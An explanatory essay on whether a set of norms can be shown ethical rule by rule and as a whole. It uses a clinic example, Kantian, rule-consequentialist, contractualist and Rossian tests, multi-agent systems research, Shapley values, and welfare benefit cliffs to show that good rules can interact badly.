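# Can a set of norms be shown to be ethical, each norm and all together?

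## What does it mean to call norms ethical one by one and together?

A norm is a rule that requires, forbids or permits a kind of action in stated circumstances. Hospitals, courts, professions and software platforms nearly always have many norms at once. Moral philosophers ask what makes such a rule right. Deontic logicians, who study obligation, ask which rules a person can obey together. Social choice theorists ask which principles a group can combine when it makes decisions. Computer scientists who work on multi-agent systems, where many people or programs act on one another, ask which rules will produce good outcomes for the whole system. All of them have to consider rules both individually and together, since one person may object to a single hospital rule while another accepts every rule but objects to their combined effect.

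In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguished the justice of a single rule from that of an institution and that of a whole social system. A rule can be unjust while the institution it belongs to is just. Rawls also thought it conceivable for a society to be unjust because of how its institutions fit together, even if each one is just taken separately. For example, one institution may lead people to expect something that another denies them. Applying these distinctions to an actual list of rules is harder than drawing them, partly because "individually ethical" and "collectively ethical" can each mean several things.

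### Norms, standards and what it takes to pass

Take a small clinic whose staff work under four norms:

1. Keep patients' confidences.
2. Warn anyone a patient seriously threatens.
3. See patients in order of arrival.
4. Treat the most urgent first.

These norms make up the clinic's norm set, meaning the norms that apply together to one group of agents, along with any priorities among them. This set has no priorities yet, so a doctor whose patient threatens a neighbour may find that two of the norms conflict.

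The word "norm" can be prescriptive or descriptive, and the two senses are easily confused. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, use it prescriptively, for obligations, prohibitions and permissions that guide behaviour. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024), norms are behaviours that software agents learn and their society then adopts, which is closer to the descriptive sense. If most of the clinic's staff gossip about patients, gossip is a norm there in the descriptive sense, but that does not justify it. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a study of how AI researchers handle such concepts, also distinguishes describing a social pattern from endorsing it, since the pattern may itself encode exclusion or domination.

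Judging whether norms are ethical requires a standard, which can be a moral theory, a list of values or a procedure. Examples are utilitarianism, the pair "privacy and safety", and the procedure of asking what patients and staff would accept after open discussion. The clinic's norms might pass one of these and fail another, so we learn little from someone who calls them ethical without naming the standard.

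Engineers distinguish verification from validation. NIST's *verification* entry, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the term as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a thing meets specified requirements. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, from a reference work for systems engineers, puts it as "The system was built right," while its *Validation (glossary)* has "The right system was built." For norms, verification means showing that a norm set meets a stated standard under stated assumptions, and validation means showing that the standard and assumptions are the right ones.

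Rawls saw no contradiction in supposing that officials administer a caste society evenly and consistently, treating like cases alike under its own rules. He called this formal justice. An inspector could verify that the society's laws conform to its principles without showing whether those principles deserve anyone's obedience. Showing that would require validation. Engineers can often settle validation by going back to the customer, but whether anything could settle it for a moral standard is disputed.

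A certificate is a public statement that a norm set has passed, and it includes the standard used, the assumptions, the evidence and the limits. The word comes from inspection work. According to a NIST lexicon, verifying a measuring instrument can end with an examiner issuing a verification certificate, but "not every verification is a validation". A certified weighing scale measures weight accurately, but the certificate doesn't establish whether weight was the right thing to measure.

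### One norm at a time

The simplest way to judge a norm is to judge it alone, for example by assessing the confidentiality norm against the standard and ignoring the other three. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) do this in *Value alignment* by representing values as preferences and computing how well a norm aligns with a value. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) also scores rules individually, giving each rule in a list of candidates its own number for the values it supports. In the paper's example, one norm supports the free movement of persons and four others support safety. The method adds up the numbers of the rules it selects, so a norm adds the same amount of value to every set that includes it. Separate constraints keep out rules that should not go together.

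That is a strong assumption, and the second reading drops it. Here the question is what changes when the norm joins a particular set. Montes and Sierra work with an alignment score, a number that says how far the outcomes under a norm set promote a chosen value. Write $A(N)$ for the score of norm set $N$. The worth of norm $n$ as an addition to $N$ is then

$$A(N \cup \{n\}) - A(N).$$

Whether adding a norm makes a set better or worse depends on both the norm and the set, so the same norm may improve one set and worsen another. A norm can even fail when judged alone and pass when judged as an addition. Rawls allowed for this when he observed that one apparent injustice may compensate for another, leaving the whole less unjust than it would be with only one of them. Suppose the clinic hands out all its appointments at eight in the morning. A norm that reserves some places for night-shift workers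 looks like favouritism by itself, but it partly offsets the disadvantage that the eight o'clock rule creates for them.

The third reading takes an average. Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the members. Imagine introducing the norms one after another, in every possible order, and recording each time how far the score moves when norm $n$ comes in. The average of those movements is the norm's Shapley value:

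$$\varphi(n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{n\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(A(S \cup \{n\}) - A(S)\bigr).$$

$S$ ranges over every subset of the other norms, including the empty set, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the norms in $S$ come before $n$. In the clinic example, there are eight such subsets for each norm. The average covers only subsets of the given norm set, so it leaves out any rule that is not on the list.

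The three readings can give different values for the same norm, as in this example with invented scores for the clinic's two queueing norms. With neither norm in force, the score is 0. The arrival norm alone scores 4, because a queue is better than a scramble, and the urgency norm alone scores 6. With both in force and no priority between them, staff lose time arguing and the score is 4. Judged alone, the arrival norm is worth +4. Added to the urgency norm, it is worth 4 − 6 = −2. On average, it is worth (4 − 2)/2 = +1. A manager who calls the arrival norm good is right on the first and third readings but wrong on the second, which is the one that matters if the urgency norm is already in force.

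An average can also mislead by hiding effects that cancel out. Montes and Sierra simulated a society with four norms on collecting taxes, redistributing the money, catching evaders and fining them. When they tuned the norms to promote equality and fairness jointly, the tax-collection norm had a Shapley value of 0.00. The norm may still have an effect, because they prove that a zero implies no effect only where putting a norm back never lowers the score, and this norm set did not meet that condition. The tax norm may help in some combinations and do harm in others.

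### All the norms together

On the weakest reading, a set of norms is collectively ethical if the agents under it can obey all of them. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, give the example of Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, who steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. If stealing is wrong, and letting the family starve is wrong when he could prevent it, then he cannot obey both norms, though each looks sound alone. Chopra and Singh decline to judge Valjean and instead fault the society that put him in this position. In a richer country, the same two norms might have good results nearly all the time, but they would still leave someone in Valjean's position with nothing permissible to do.

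On the second reading, the question is whether following the norms has acceptable results. Chopra and Singh imagine a transport system of driverless cars whose owners, makers, regulators and other parties have deliberated and agreed on norms, including some meant to protect privacy. The manufacturer then monitors passengers' conversations in the car to target advertisements, which no norm forbids. Everyone can and does obey the whole set, yet the passengers lose some of the privacy the norms were meant to protect. Chopra and Singh also take an example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a lender's algorithm uses no racial criterion but still rejects worthy Black applicants. A regulator could find that the lender broke no fair-lending norm and still find the outcome questionable.

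Software can check the first reading without checking the second. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) sets out rules for systems that use people's financial data in mental health care, such as a ban on collecting data without valid consent. A solver, a program that searches for a situation in which every formula in a list holds, found one for these rules. The paper says that this check concerns logical consistency, not realistic behaviour, and it tests particular scenarios separately. The distinction matters because a world in which nobody collects any data would satisfy every ban on collecting it without helping any patients.

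Calling norms ethical also requires choosing how good their results must be and under what assumptions. Hooker (2000), in *Ideal Code, Real World*, defends rule-consequentialism, on which a set of rules passes only if no alternative has greater expected value. That is stricter than requiring acceptable results. He also judges rules by roughly what would happen if people in general internalized them, which differs from assuming full compliance, where every agent obeys every norm. It also matters whether actions are assessed over time. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) describes how repeated actions can build up into dependency or weakened oversight even while each one is compliant, so checking each action separately would find no violation.

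On the third reading, calling norms ethical together means that the set as a whole can be justified to the people under it. Suppose the clinic decides to take bookings only by telephone, and average waiting times halve. Staff and patients can comply and the total benefit goes up, but a deaf patient can no longer make an appointment. The others' gains give her little reason to accept the rule. Rawls held a similar view about liberty, that a greater good for others does not make up for some people's loss of freedom. A defender of the second reading can reply that fairness is one of the values to be scored, and that the telephone rule would fail on a proper score. With that change the two readings agree more often, but they still require different evidence, because a score measures how things go overall, while a justification has to give each person a reason.

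In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of his book, Rawls names coordination, efficiency and stability as other social problems connected with justice. People's plans have to be compatible, carrying them out should serve social ends efficiently, and people must comply willingly enough for the arrangement to last. The driverless-car case shows that the connection is loose, because the parties had agreed on the norms beforehand and the results still went against them.

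### Systems of people and software

Most computing research on ethics looks at a single agent facing a hard choice. Chopra and Singh ask instead whether a sociotechnical system, meaning people and organisations together with the technology that acts for them, is ethical. They argue that the ethics of an agent's action depends on the ethics of the system around it. They define a system as ethical by a chosen list of values, *V*, at a given moment if and only if its outcomes at that moment agree with *V*. Two systems can therefore each be ethical by their own values but unethical by the other's, and a system that is ethical today may not be next year.

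This is the second of the three collective readings. Valjean's predicament counts against his society because either choice leads to a bad outcome, and the deaf patient's case counts only if *V* includes a value that covers it. The definition also accepts any *V*, so an assessor who applies it verifies without validating. Chopra and Singh rely on governance to keep norms, outcomes and values aligned. In the lending case, the regulator might rewrite the non-discrimination norms to close the loophole and require lenders to report on outcomes every quarter. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) name this approach macro ethics in *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems* and want systematic methods for building principles from moral philosophy into it.

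Murukannaiah, Ajmeri, Jonker and Singh (2020) give the fullest statement of the problem for such systems in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*. They distinguish stakeholders, who have an interest in the system, from principals, who make decisions in it. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician are principals. The patient is a stakeholder who generally makes no decisions, which is a good reason to ask for a justification as well as a result.

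Their central notion is the ethical posture. An individual ethical posture is the way an agent responds to the value preferences of the people its actions affect. Under one such posture, an agent decides ethically when it accommodates other people's preferences as well as its own user's. A systemic ethical posture is the way designers specify the whole system in light of its stakeholders' value preferences. An egalitarian posture minimises disparities in how well stakeholders' preferences are met, and a utilitarian posture maximises total welfare regardless of disparities. The telephone-only clinic could satisfy the utilitarian posture and fail the egalitarian one. "Individual" refers to the agent rather than the norm, so an individual posture does not yet establish whether any single norm is good. The systemic posture comes closer to a standard for a set of norms.

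Murukannaiah and colleagues list six research questions, with separate ones for verification and simulation. The verification question is how to show that a system's specification satisfies stakeholders' requirements under a given systemic posture. The simulation question is how to let stakeholders assess the specification given the postures of the people who would take part. Their example is an agent that decides how loudly a phone should ring. Verification might show that the specification always favours safety over privacy, so a relative's call rings loudly wherever the user is. Simulation might also show that a user who travels for work and attends meetings will break the norms of those places more often under this specification, and that other people's agents will sanction the user's agent for it.

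The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Murukannaiah and colleagues acknowledge that autonomous participants may violate any norm, so a proof about the norms alone does not show what will happen. They expect that researchers will have to work out what "correct" means before they can verify it, and will have to assess a system separately from the agents in it. An agent's correctness would depend on the system it joins, so the same phone agent could be correct in a household but not in a library.

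## Can a single norm be judged without looking at the others?

Whether a norm is ethical may depend on its surroundings, much as the phone agent is correct in a household but not in a library. Moral theories disagree about how much it depends on them. Kant tested principles of action one at a time, while rule-consequentialists compare whole codes. Contractualists consider objections to single principles but weigh them against the alternatives. Some philosophers doubt that any general norm could pass a test.

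### Kant's test for one maxim

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, held that all moral requirements rest on a principle he called the categorical imperative. In its first version, the Formula of Universal Law, it requires people to act only on maxims that they could at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the personal policy on which someone acts, and it has the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* follows Onora O'Neill and Rawls in setting out the test as four steps:

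1. State the maxim behind the proposed action.
2. Recast it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances must act the same way.
3. Ask whether anyone could even conceive of the maxim in a world with that law.
4. If so, ask whether you could rationally will to act on it in that world.

In one of Kant's examples, a person who needs money considers promising to repay a loan without intending to. If everyone made such promises whenever it helped them, and everyone knew it, nobody would believe a promise, so there would be no practice of promising for the borrower to exploit. The maxim therefore fails at the third step, a failure philosophers call a contradiction in conception. This gives everyone a perfect duty never to act on that maxim, with no exceptions to suit their inclinations.

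A maxim can pass the third step and still fail the fourth. A world in which nobody develops any talents is conceivable, though it would be primitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument against willing such a world from three premises. First, everyone necessarily wills their own happiness. Second, happiness requires some developed talents, including other people's, since nobody can enjoy playing the piano unless somebody has learned to build one. Third, a rational agent wills the necessary and available means to their ends. Someone who neglects their talents for the sake of enjoyment therefore can't will that everyone do so, because that would remove the means to their own end. This contradiction in the will yields an imperfect duty to develop one's talents sometimes and to some extent.

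Kant's test links a maxim, which belongs to one person, to a norm, which applies to a group. If the maxim fails, a norm forbids everyone to act on it, and if it passes, everyone has permission to act on it.

Korsgaard argues that what people can will depends on what they can will without contradiction, not on personal taste. Philosophers still disagree about what kind of contradiction matters. If it has to be a logical one, the test works for promising, which depends on a convention, but has trouble with violence, because a world in which everyone kills for money is conceivable. Korsgaard and O'Neill defend a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted that way. Killing for money fails on this reading because someone else would soon kill the killer for the same money.

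Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, turns the practical reading into a formal logic, intended for software agents that evaluate the purposes of actions as well as the actions themselves. In the running example, Karli wants money to travel and considers making a false promise to her friend Jan. The method replaces the names with variables and produces this law:

$$\forall a_1\,\bigl(\text{Wills}(a_1, \text{HasTravelMoney}(a_1)) \rightarrow \exists a_2\,\text{Does}(a_1, \text{falsePromise}(a_2))\bigr).$$

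Karli may act on her maxim only if a false promise would still get her travel money in a world where everyone who aims to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. It wouldn't, because Jan would not believe her.

Olson gives the system no list of moral rules, but it needs non-moral background knowledge, such as how lenders react to borrowers who lie. Some of that knowledge is about norms people already follow. Hegel objected that universal theft contradicts nothing unless one already assumes that there should be property. The practical reading answers much of this objection, since other thieves would defeat the purpose of a thief who wants to keep what he steals, whether or not property is good. But a false promise can work, or stop working, only where people have a practice of promising. Kant's test can therefore be applied to a maxim without using other moral principles as premises,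 but it still relies on facts about how people live together.

The wording of the maxim also matters. A borrower might try to pass the test by adding details, such as the lender's name and the date, so that the resulting law would hardly ever apply. One reply is that if everyone knows the law, the named lender knows it too and will refuse. Olson leaves all circumstances out of maxims for now, because including them lets people tailor a maxim to get the verdict they want. This is a drawback for anyone checking norms like the clinic's, since "warn anyone a patient seriously threatens" consists mostly of circumstances.

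### Maxims that pass alone but not together

Elijah Millgram describes how recent Kantians turn the formula into a procedure. It begins when someone thinks of a possible action and identifies its maxim. The procedure tests only one maxim at a time, so the imagined world contains only one new law.

Suppose a doctor has one spare hour a week. She could adopt the maxim of spending it on housebound patients in order to help people in need, or the maxim of spending it at a homeless shelter for the same purpose. Both groups already get basic care from others, so neither would be abandoned if all the spare hours went to the other. Each maxim seems to pass. We can conceive of a world in which everyone with a spare hour visits the housebound, the visits still help, and the doctor could will to live there. The same is true of the shelter.

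Now make both maxims laws at once. Let $W(a)$ mean that person $a$ aims to help people in need with the spare hour, $H(a)$ that $a$ spends the whole hour on the housebound, and $S(a)$ that $a$ spends it all at the shelter. For every person $a$,

$$W(a) \rightarrow H(a), \qquad W(a) \rightarrow S(a), \qquad \neg\bigl(H(a) \land S(a)\bigr).$$

The first two statements are the laws, and the third is the fact that nobody can use the same hour twice. Together they imply $\neg W(a)$, so nobody in this world aims to help people in need with the spare hour. But the doctor has that aim, since it is part of both maxims. The contradiction resembles the one in the lying promise, except that neither maxim produces it alone.

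A Kantian can reply that passing the test only makes a maxim permissible. The doctor may visit the housebound and she may go to the shelter, but she isn't required to do both, so there is no contradiction. This is a good defence of Kant's test as a test of maxims, but it doesn't help a clinic that makes both maxims compulsory, because its doctors couldn't then follow both.

Kantians can also point out that the duty to help others is imperfect. If the maxims require only that the doctor give some of her spare time to each group, both can be laws together, but they leave open who gets the hour in any given week. If every doctor happens to choose the shelter this month, the housebound get no visits from doctors, though no doctor has yet done anything wrong.

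Another of Kant's formulas suits this problem better. It requires people to act as lawmaking members of a possible "kingdom of ends", a union of rational beings under common laws. *About the Groundwork* describes this as a change from the first-person singular to the plural. People are to legislate together for a shared realm, and all are responsible for managing the conflicts that arise as each pursues private ends. Doctors legislating together could draw up a rota, an option that would never come up in a test of one doctor's maxim.

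But Kant said that his formulas were equivalent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most straightforward interpretation is that they generate exactly the same duties. The spare hour example casts some doubt on that claim, because a duty to keep to a rota seems to follow from legislating together but not from testing either maxim. One could read the later formula into the first, so that universalising a maxim already means fitting it together with everyone else's. *The Will of All in Kant's Groundwork* accepts neither that reading nor the denial of equivalence, and distinguishes the universality of the first formula from the universality of a will shared by all.

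For public law, the Kantian demand clearly concerns the whole set of norms. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright argues from Kant's philosophy of law that enforceable laws must be consistent, precise and minimally justifiable in a system. When legal duties conflict, Wright wants the logic to expose the conflict so that people can resolve it by qualifying the duties. The clinic would have to write an exception for serious threats into its confidentiality norm, even if the norm looked faultless by itself.

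### Hooker's contest between codes

Rule-consequentialists start from the code. George Berkeley held in 1712 that rules should serve the good of mankind but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*. In Hooker's modern version, the test runs roughly as follows:

1. List the codes of rules that people might teach the next generation.
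2. For each code, suppose that the overwhelming majority internalise it, so that they are disposed to follow it, feel guilty when they break it and think these dispositions justified.
3. Estimate the expected value of the result in well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and subtract the cost of teaching the code.
4. Select a code that no alternative beats.
5. Call an act wrong if that code forbids it.

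No rule gets a score of its own at any step. The cost of teaching shows why this matters even when a rule does the same amount of good everywhere. Write the value of a code $C$ as $V(C) = B(C) - T(C)$, where $B$ is the benefit once people have internalised it and $T$ is the cost of getting them to do so. Suppose a clinic is considering a rule that staff explain every delay to the patients waiting, and that the rule always adds 3 to the benefit. These figures are invented:

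| Code | Benefit | Teaching cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four norms | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Four norms plus the delay rule | 23 | 5 | 18 |
| Twelve norms | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Twelve norms plus the delay rule | 43 | 25 | 18 |

The delay rule improves the short code. In the long code, teaching it does more harm than good, because new staff start to confuse the rules. The best of the four codes has twelve norms and leaves out the delay rule, so the rule fails Hooker's test. An inspector who saw only the short code would have passed the rule.

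Two codes can also be tied for best. A code that has everyone drive on the left may be as good as one that has everyone drive on the right. One justified code then requires driving on the left and another forbids it, so it would be odd to ask whether that rule is right in isolation. Taking one rule from each code would be worse than adopting either code.

Searching for the best code is hard because even twenty candidate rules can form $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ codes, before any changes to their wording or priorities. A more practical method is to start with the existing code and change one rule at a time, but this could miss a better code that differs in two rules if introducing either rule alone would do harm.

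Act-consequentialists don't have to compare codes, because they judge each act directly by its consequences. They can still recommend rules for making decisions, since people who calculate from scratch make mistakes. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules, but thinks it can be problematic to do this while denying that rules play any part in making acts right. For example, an act-consequentialist may tell a doctor to follow a confidentiality rule, but must still say that she acted wrongly if she kept a confidence when breaking it would have done slightly more good. On this view, a norm that passes is a useful tool, but breaking it isn't wrong in itself.

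Judging codes as wholes also has a moral drawback. If someone complains that a rule burdens her heavily, the answer may be that the rule belongs to the best code overall. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes this answer less likely, but her complaint is still one quantity among many in the calculation.

### Scanlon and the reasonable objection

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism gives that complaint a larger role. Everson's *A Unified Moral Terrain?* separates its claim that an act is right if and only if it is permitted by principles that nobody could reasonably reject from its claim that people ought to treat rational creatures only in ways that such principles would allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism presents this as an interpretation of Kant's idea that we should never treat persons merely as means.

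To test a principle, one first works out what each person would have to bear if people generally accepted it. One then does the same for the alternatives, including a principle that forbids what the first one permits. A person's objection succeeds if the burden on her is serious and others could avoid imposing it without giving someone else an equally strong objection. In a simplified form, let $b_i(P)$ be the burden on person $i$ under principle $P$. Someone can reasonably reject $P$ if there is an available alternative $Q$ such that

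$$\max_i b_i(P) > \max_i b_i(Q).$$

The formula leaves out a lot, since deciding what is reasonable takes judgement and not every objection is about the size of a burden. But it does show that a principle can fail only if there is an alternative to compare it with. The deaf patient from the earlier example has a strong objection to telephone-only bookings if the clinic could easily accept text messages. If the only alternative were to make everyone queue from dawn, including patients too ill to stand, her objection would be weaker, even though the telephone rule would burden her just as much.

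Whether someone has reason to reject a rule also depends on the other principles in force. Suppose the clinic already requires the receptionist to book appointments for anyone who can't use a telephone, and that this works without delay. The deaf patient then has little reason to reject the telephone rule. If the clinic drops the receptionist's duty to save money, her objection returns, even though the telephone rule hasn't changed. A certificate for the telephone rule would therefore have to mention the receptionist's duty.

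Burdens can also add up across principles. Suppose three principles require the newest nurse to work most of the night shifts, choose her holidays last and cover for absent colleagues. She might have no decisive objection to any one of them, since someone has to bear each burden. But she can reasonably object to bearing all three. A contractualist who considers only one principle at a time, ignoring what the others already demand of her, will miss this objection.

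Comparing principles doesn't always resolve a conflict. Suppose two people in a shipwreck have only one life vest. Either could object to a principle that lets the other take it by force, and either could object to one that forbids both from taking it, since both would then have to drown. If every available principle is open to rejection, nothing the two do counts as right. Scanlon considers whether other people's objections might stop counting when someone faces a very great loss, but doubts it. He also suggests that nobody can reasonably reject a principle entitling each person to struggle for survival, because it treats both as being in the same position, though this principle doesn't settle who gets the vest.

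Jussi Suikkanen notes another complaint, that Scanlon's view has implausible consequences for how we should treat groups of different sizes. If each person's objection is considered separately, thousands of people who each bear a moderate burden may lose to one person whose burden is slightly heavier. Suikkanen treats Scanlon's view as one version of a general contractualist framework that allows many others. Someone who wants numbers to count could therefore adopt a different version, under which different norms could pass, and still hold that principles should be justified to people.

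### Ross's duties and the particularist challenge

W. D. Ross, an early twentieth-century British philosopher, listed basic duties with no fixed ranking. They include keeping promises, repairing the wrongs one has done, helping others and not injuring them. Each is a duty other things being equal. In a particular case, a person works out which duties apply and then judges which is weightiest.

No fixed ranking of duties would work. If promises always came before preventing injury, a doctor who had promised to be home by six would have to walk past someone bleeding in the street. If preventing injury always came first, she could break a solemn promise to spare somebody a bruise. Which duty should come first depends on how serious each consideration is in the particular case, and a list of duties doesn't contain that information.

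On Ross's view, we can judge each norm separately and find it sound, even though the whole set doesn't determine what anyone should do. The clinic's confidentiality norm gives the doctor a real reason to stay silent, and the duty to warn gives her a real reason to speak. If each duty holds only other things being equal, the two don't contradict each other, but she still has to decide between them. The clinic could add a rule that warnings come first when a threat is serious. That rule would need its own defence, because it doesn't follow from the soundness of the two duties.

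Ross thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, denies that general norms can have even this much authority. He holds that a feature which counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. The fact that a joke would make people laugh is usually a reason to tell it, but if they would be laughing at a frightened patient, their laughter counts against telling it. If every feature can vary in this way, no general norm about jokes, promises or harm could be shown to state what always matters.

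Everson observes that militant particularists would deny even Scanlon's claim that right acts are those permitted by principles nobody could reasonably reject, and finds their position implausible. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply more usefully that even if a feature's force varies from case to case, a principle can state the conditions on which it varies. For example, a promise might be a reason to keep it unless the other person extorted it or has since released the promiser. The variation particularists point to is then part of the norm's content.

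This shows that "there are no true principles" doesn't follow from "the force of a reason changes with context", but it doesn't show that anyone can finish the list of conditions. A flat rule against causing harm would forbid a surgeon to cut into a willing patient, as Olson points out, so we add an exception for consent. Then we have to say what counts as consent when a patient is confused, or when relatives are pressing her to agree. A particularist will expect such questions to keep arising without end, while a defender of principles will expect them to become rare enough to manage. For a small clinic with familiar cases, the second expectation seems reasonable, though it needs checking against those cases.

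Adding conditions to make a norm more accurate may also make it harder to judge on its own, because many such conditions refer to other norms. "Keep patients' confidences unless you have a duty to warn" is a better rule than "Keep patients' confidences", but nobody can apply it without knowing when there is a duty to warn.

### Norm first or set first

Suppose the clinic wants to add a fifth norm, that staff answer every patient's message the same day. Kantians would first ask whether the policy behind the norm could be a universal law, and would reject the norm immediately if it could not. If it passed, they would still have to ask whether people could legislate it together with the other four, since answering messages takes time away from treating urgent patients. On Hooker's view, the new norm can't be judged separately. Adding it means comparing whole sets of norms again, and one of the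 old norms might have to go.

Scanlon's test requires going back and forth between the whole set and its individual norms. The clinic needs a draft of the whole set before it can tell how the message rule would burden anyone. It can then hear objections to particular norms, change one, and go back to the people whose burdens have changed. This may not end quickly, because relieving the receptionist may mean more work for the nurses. On Ross's view, the clinic can first decide whether patients are owed prompt answers, then weigh that duty against others in each case. Dancy would have the clinic start with the cases and treat the norm as a reminder of what often matters.

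The order in which a clinic judges single norms and the whole set can affect which norms it keeps. If it first removes every norm that looks unfair by itself, it would lose the reserved appointments for night-shift workers, even though they make the whole set fairer. If it judges only the set, it may keep the telephone rule because average waits are short, and never ask the deaf patient what she thinks of it.

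## Can good norms make a bad set, and can the effect be measured?

Sound norms can make an unsound set, and a norm that is bad by itself doesn't always make a set worse. So a clinic can't reliably choose its norms by checking them one at a time, adopting those that pass and throwing out those that fail. Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why.

### Three reasonable benefits

Governments often reduce a benefit gradually as a family earns more, so that the money goes mainly to people who need it. If a benefit falls by 40 cents for every extra dollar of earnings, a parent who earns another dollar keeps 60 cents of it, which seems a fair compromise between helping poor families and leaving them a reason to work. But if the family receives three such benefits, for food, housing and childcare, it loses $1.20 in benefits for each extra dollar and ends up 20 cents poorer.

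A family's effective marginal tax rate is the share of an extra dollar of earnings that it loses to higher taxes and lower benefits. ASPE, the policy office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, calls a rate of 100 percent or more a "cliff effect" and notes that families may turn down pay rises or extra hours to avoid losing benefits. Rates vary a lot with income. In the Niskanen Center's *Work disincentives hit the near poor hardest*, one example family's rate averages 52 percent between no earnings and the poverty line, because some tax credits grow with earnings and lower the rate. Past a certain income, these credits shrink too. The Niskanen Center's example is the federal earned income tax credit, which falls by about 21 cents per extra dollar for workers with two children, while state versions of the credit also fall.

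Full Stack Economics' *There are too many hidden "tax rates" in the welfare system* reports a calculation by the economist Ed Dolan for a hypothetical Boston family of one adult and two children. The family's hidden tax rate is over 103 percent as its earnings rise from $22,000 to $44,000, so it becomes worse off by earning more. Such cases are uncommon. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP) points out that a family faces a rate of 90 to 100 percent only if it is on several programmes at once and has an income at which several of them are shrinking. In 2012, about 90 percent of families with incomes between the poverty line and one and a half times that level faced rates below 60 percent. An inspector who looked only at typical families could therefore miss the problem.

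In the example with three benefits, each rule takes 40 cents of each extra dollar earned, whether or not the others exist, so the losses add up. The mistake is to check each rule separately, when only their total can break the requirement that earning more should not make a family poorer. One fix is a rule about the total, such as a cap of 60 cents on combined withdrawals. Another is to apply each reduction to what the family has left of the dollar after the previous one. The family would then keep $0.6^3 = 0.216$ of it, or about 22 cents, and no number of such benefits could take it all.

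### Measuring interaction

Other norms do change each other's effects. For example, the clinic might have two rules about complaints. Rule *a* lets patients complain about staff anonymously. Rule *b* suspends a staff member as soon as a complaint arrives. With only *a*, frightened patients speak up and a manager looks into what they report. With only *b*, patients get quick protection, and because they have to sign their complaints, few people invent them. With both rules, anyone with a grudge can get a nurse suspended at no risk to themselves.

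Let $V$ be the value of a set of norms, with these invented scores: $V(\text{none}) = 0$, $V(a) = 2$, $V(b) = 3$ and $V(ab) = -1$. If the rules worked independently, the pair would score 5. The interaction is the difference between the pair's actual score and that sum:

$$I(a,b) = V(ab) - V(a) - V(b) + V(\text{none}) = -1 - 2 - 3 + 0 = -6.$$

$V(\text{none})$ appears with a plus sign because $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ both include the starting point, and subtracting them takes it away once too often.

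The Shapley value averages a norm's effect over every order in which the norms could be introduced. Rule *a* changes the score by 2 if it comes first and by −4 (from 3 to −1) if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −1. Rule *b* changes the score by 3 if it comes first and by −3 (from 2 to −1) if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. With two norms, the method always divides the interaction equally, so here each rule's Shapley value is 3 points lower than its effect alone.

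A manager would be wrong to read these numbers as grades. Rule *b* gets 0, but it is the best single rule, and dropping it from the pair would raise the score from −1 to 2. The interaction of −6 is more useful because it shows that the problem comes from combining the rules. The clinic might then keep both rules but amend them, for instance by suspending staff immediately only when the complaint is signed.

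Testing pairs isn't always enough. Go back to the three benefits and score a set 1 if earning more leaves the family better off and 0 if it doesn't, ignoring all the other good that benefits do. The score is 1 with no benefits, with any one of them and with any two, so every pair has an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. With all three the score is 0. Call the benefits $a$, $b$ and $c$. The three-way interaction is what remains after accounting for every smaller combination:

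$$V(abc) - V(ab) - V(ac) - V(bc) + V(a) + V(b) + V(c) - V(\text{none}) = 0 - 3 + 3 - 1 = -1.$$

An inspector who tested every pair of benefits would find nothing wrong. The example also shows that interaction depends on the measure, since the benefits interact when the result is scored as pass or fail but not when it is measured in dollars.

### The one-sided lawyer

Norms can also improve each other. A trial lawyer presents only the facts that help her client, and she may try to make a witness look unreliable even if she believes him. Someone who advised a friend this way would be manipulating them. But in an adversarial trial, another lawyer does the same for the opposing side, a judge enforces rules of evidence, and someone impartial decides the case. Defenders of the system argue that courts find out more this way than if each lawyer tried to be neutral, and that it protects accused people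 better.

Suppose a trial scores 0 if neither side has a one-sided lawyer, −4 if only one side does, and 5 if both do. The interaction is 5 − (−4) − (−4) + 0 = 13. One-sided advocacy for the defence fails when judged alone, because it lowers the score by 4, but it raises the score by 9 when the prosecution already has a one-sided lawyer.

Critics object that a good system does not excuse what the lawyer does within it. The defence depends on the other parts of the system being in place. A tenant who has no lawyer against a landlord who has one is in the −4 case, whatever the merits of adversarial trials in general. A system can also be valuable without needing every tactic it permits. If trials would work just as well with a rule against discrediting witnesses whom the lawyer knows to be truthful, then the value of trials doesn't justify the tactic. And even if the tactic does make verdicts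 slightly more accurate overall, that may not justify it to the witness it humiliates.

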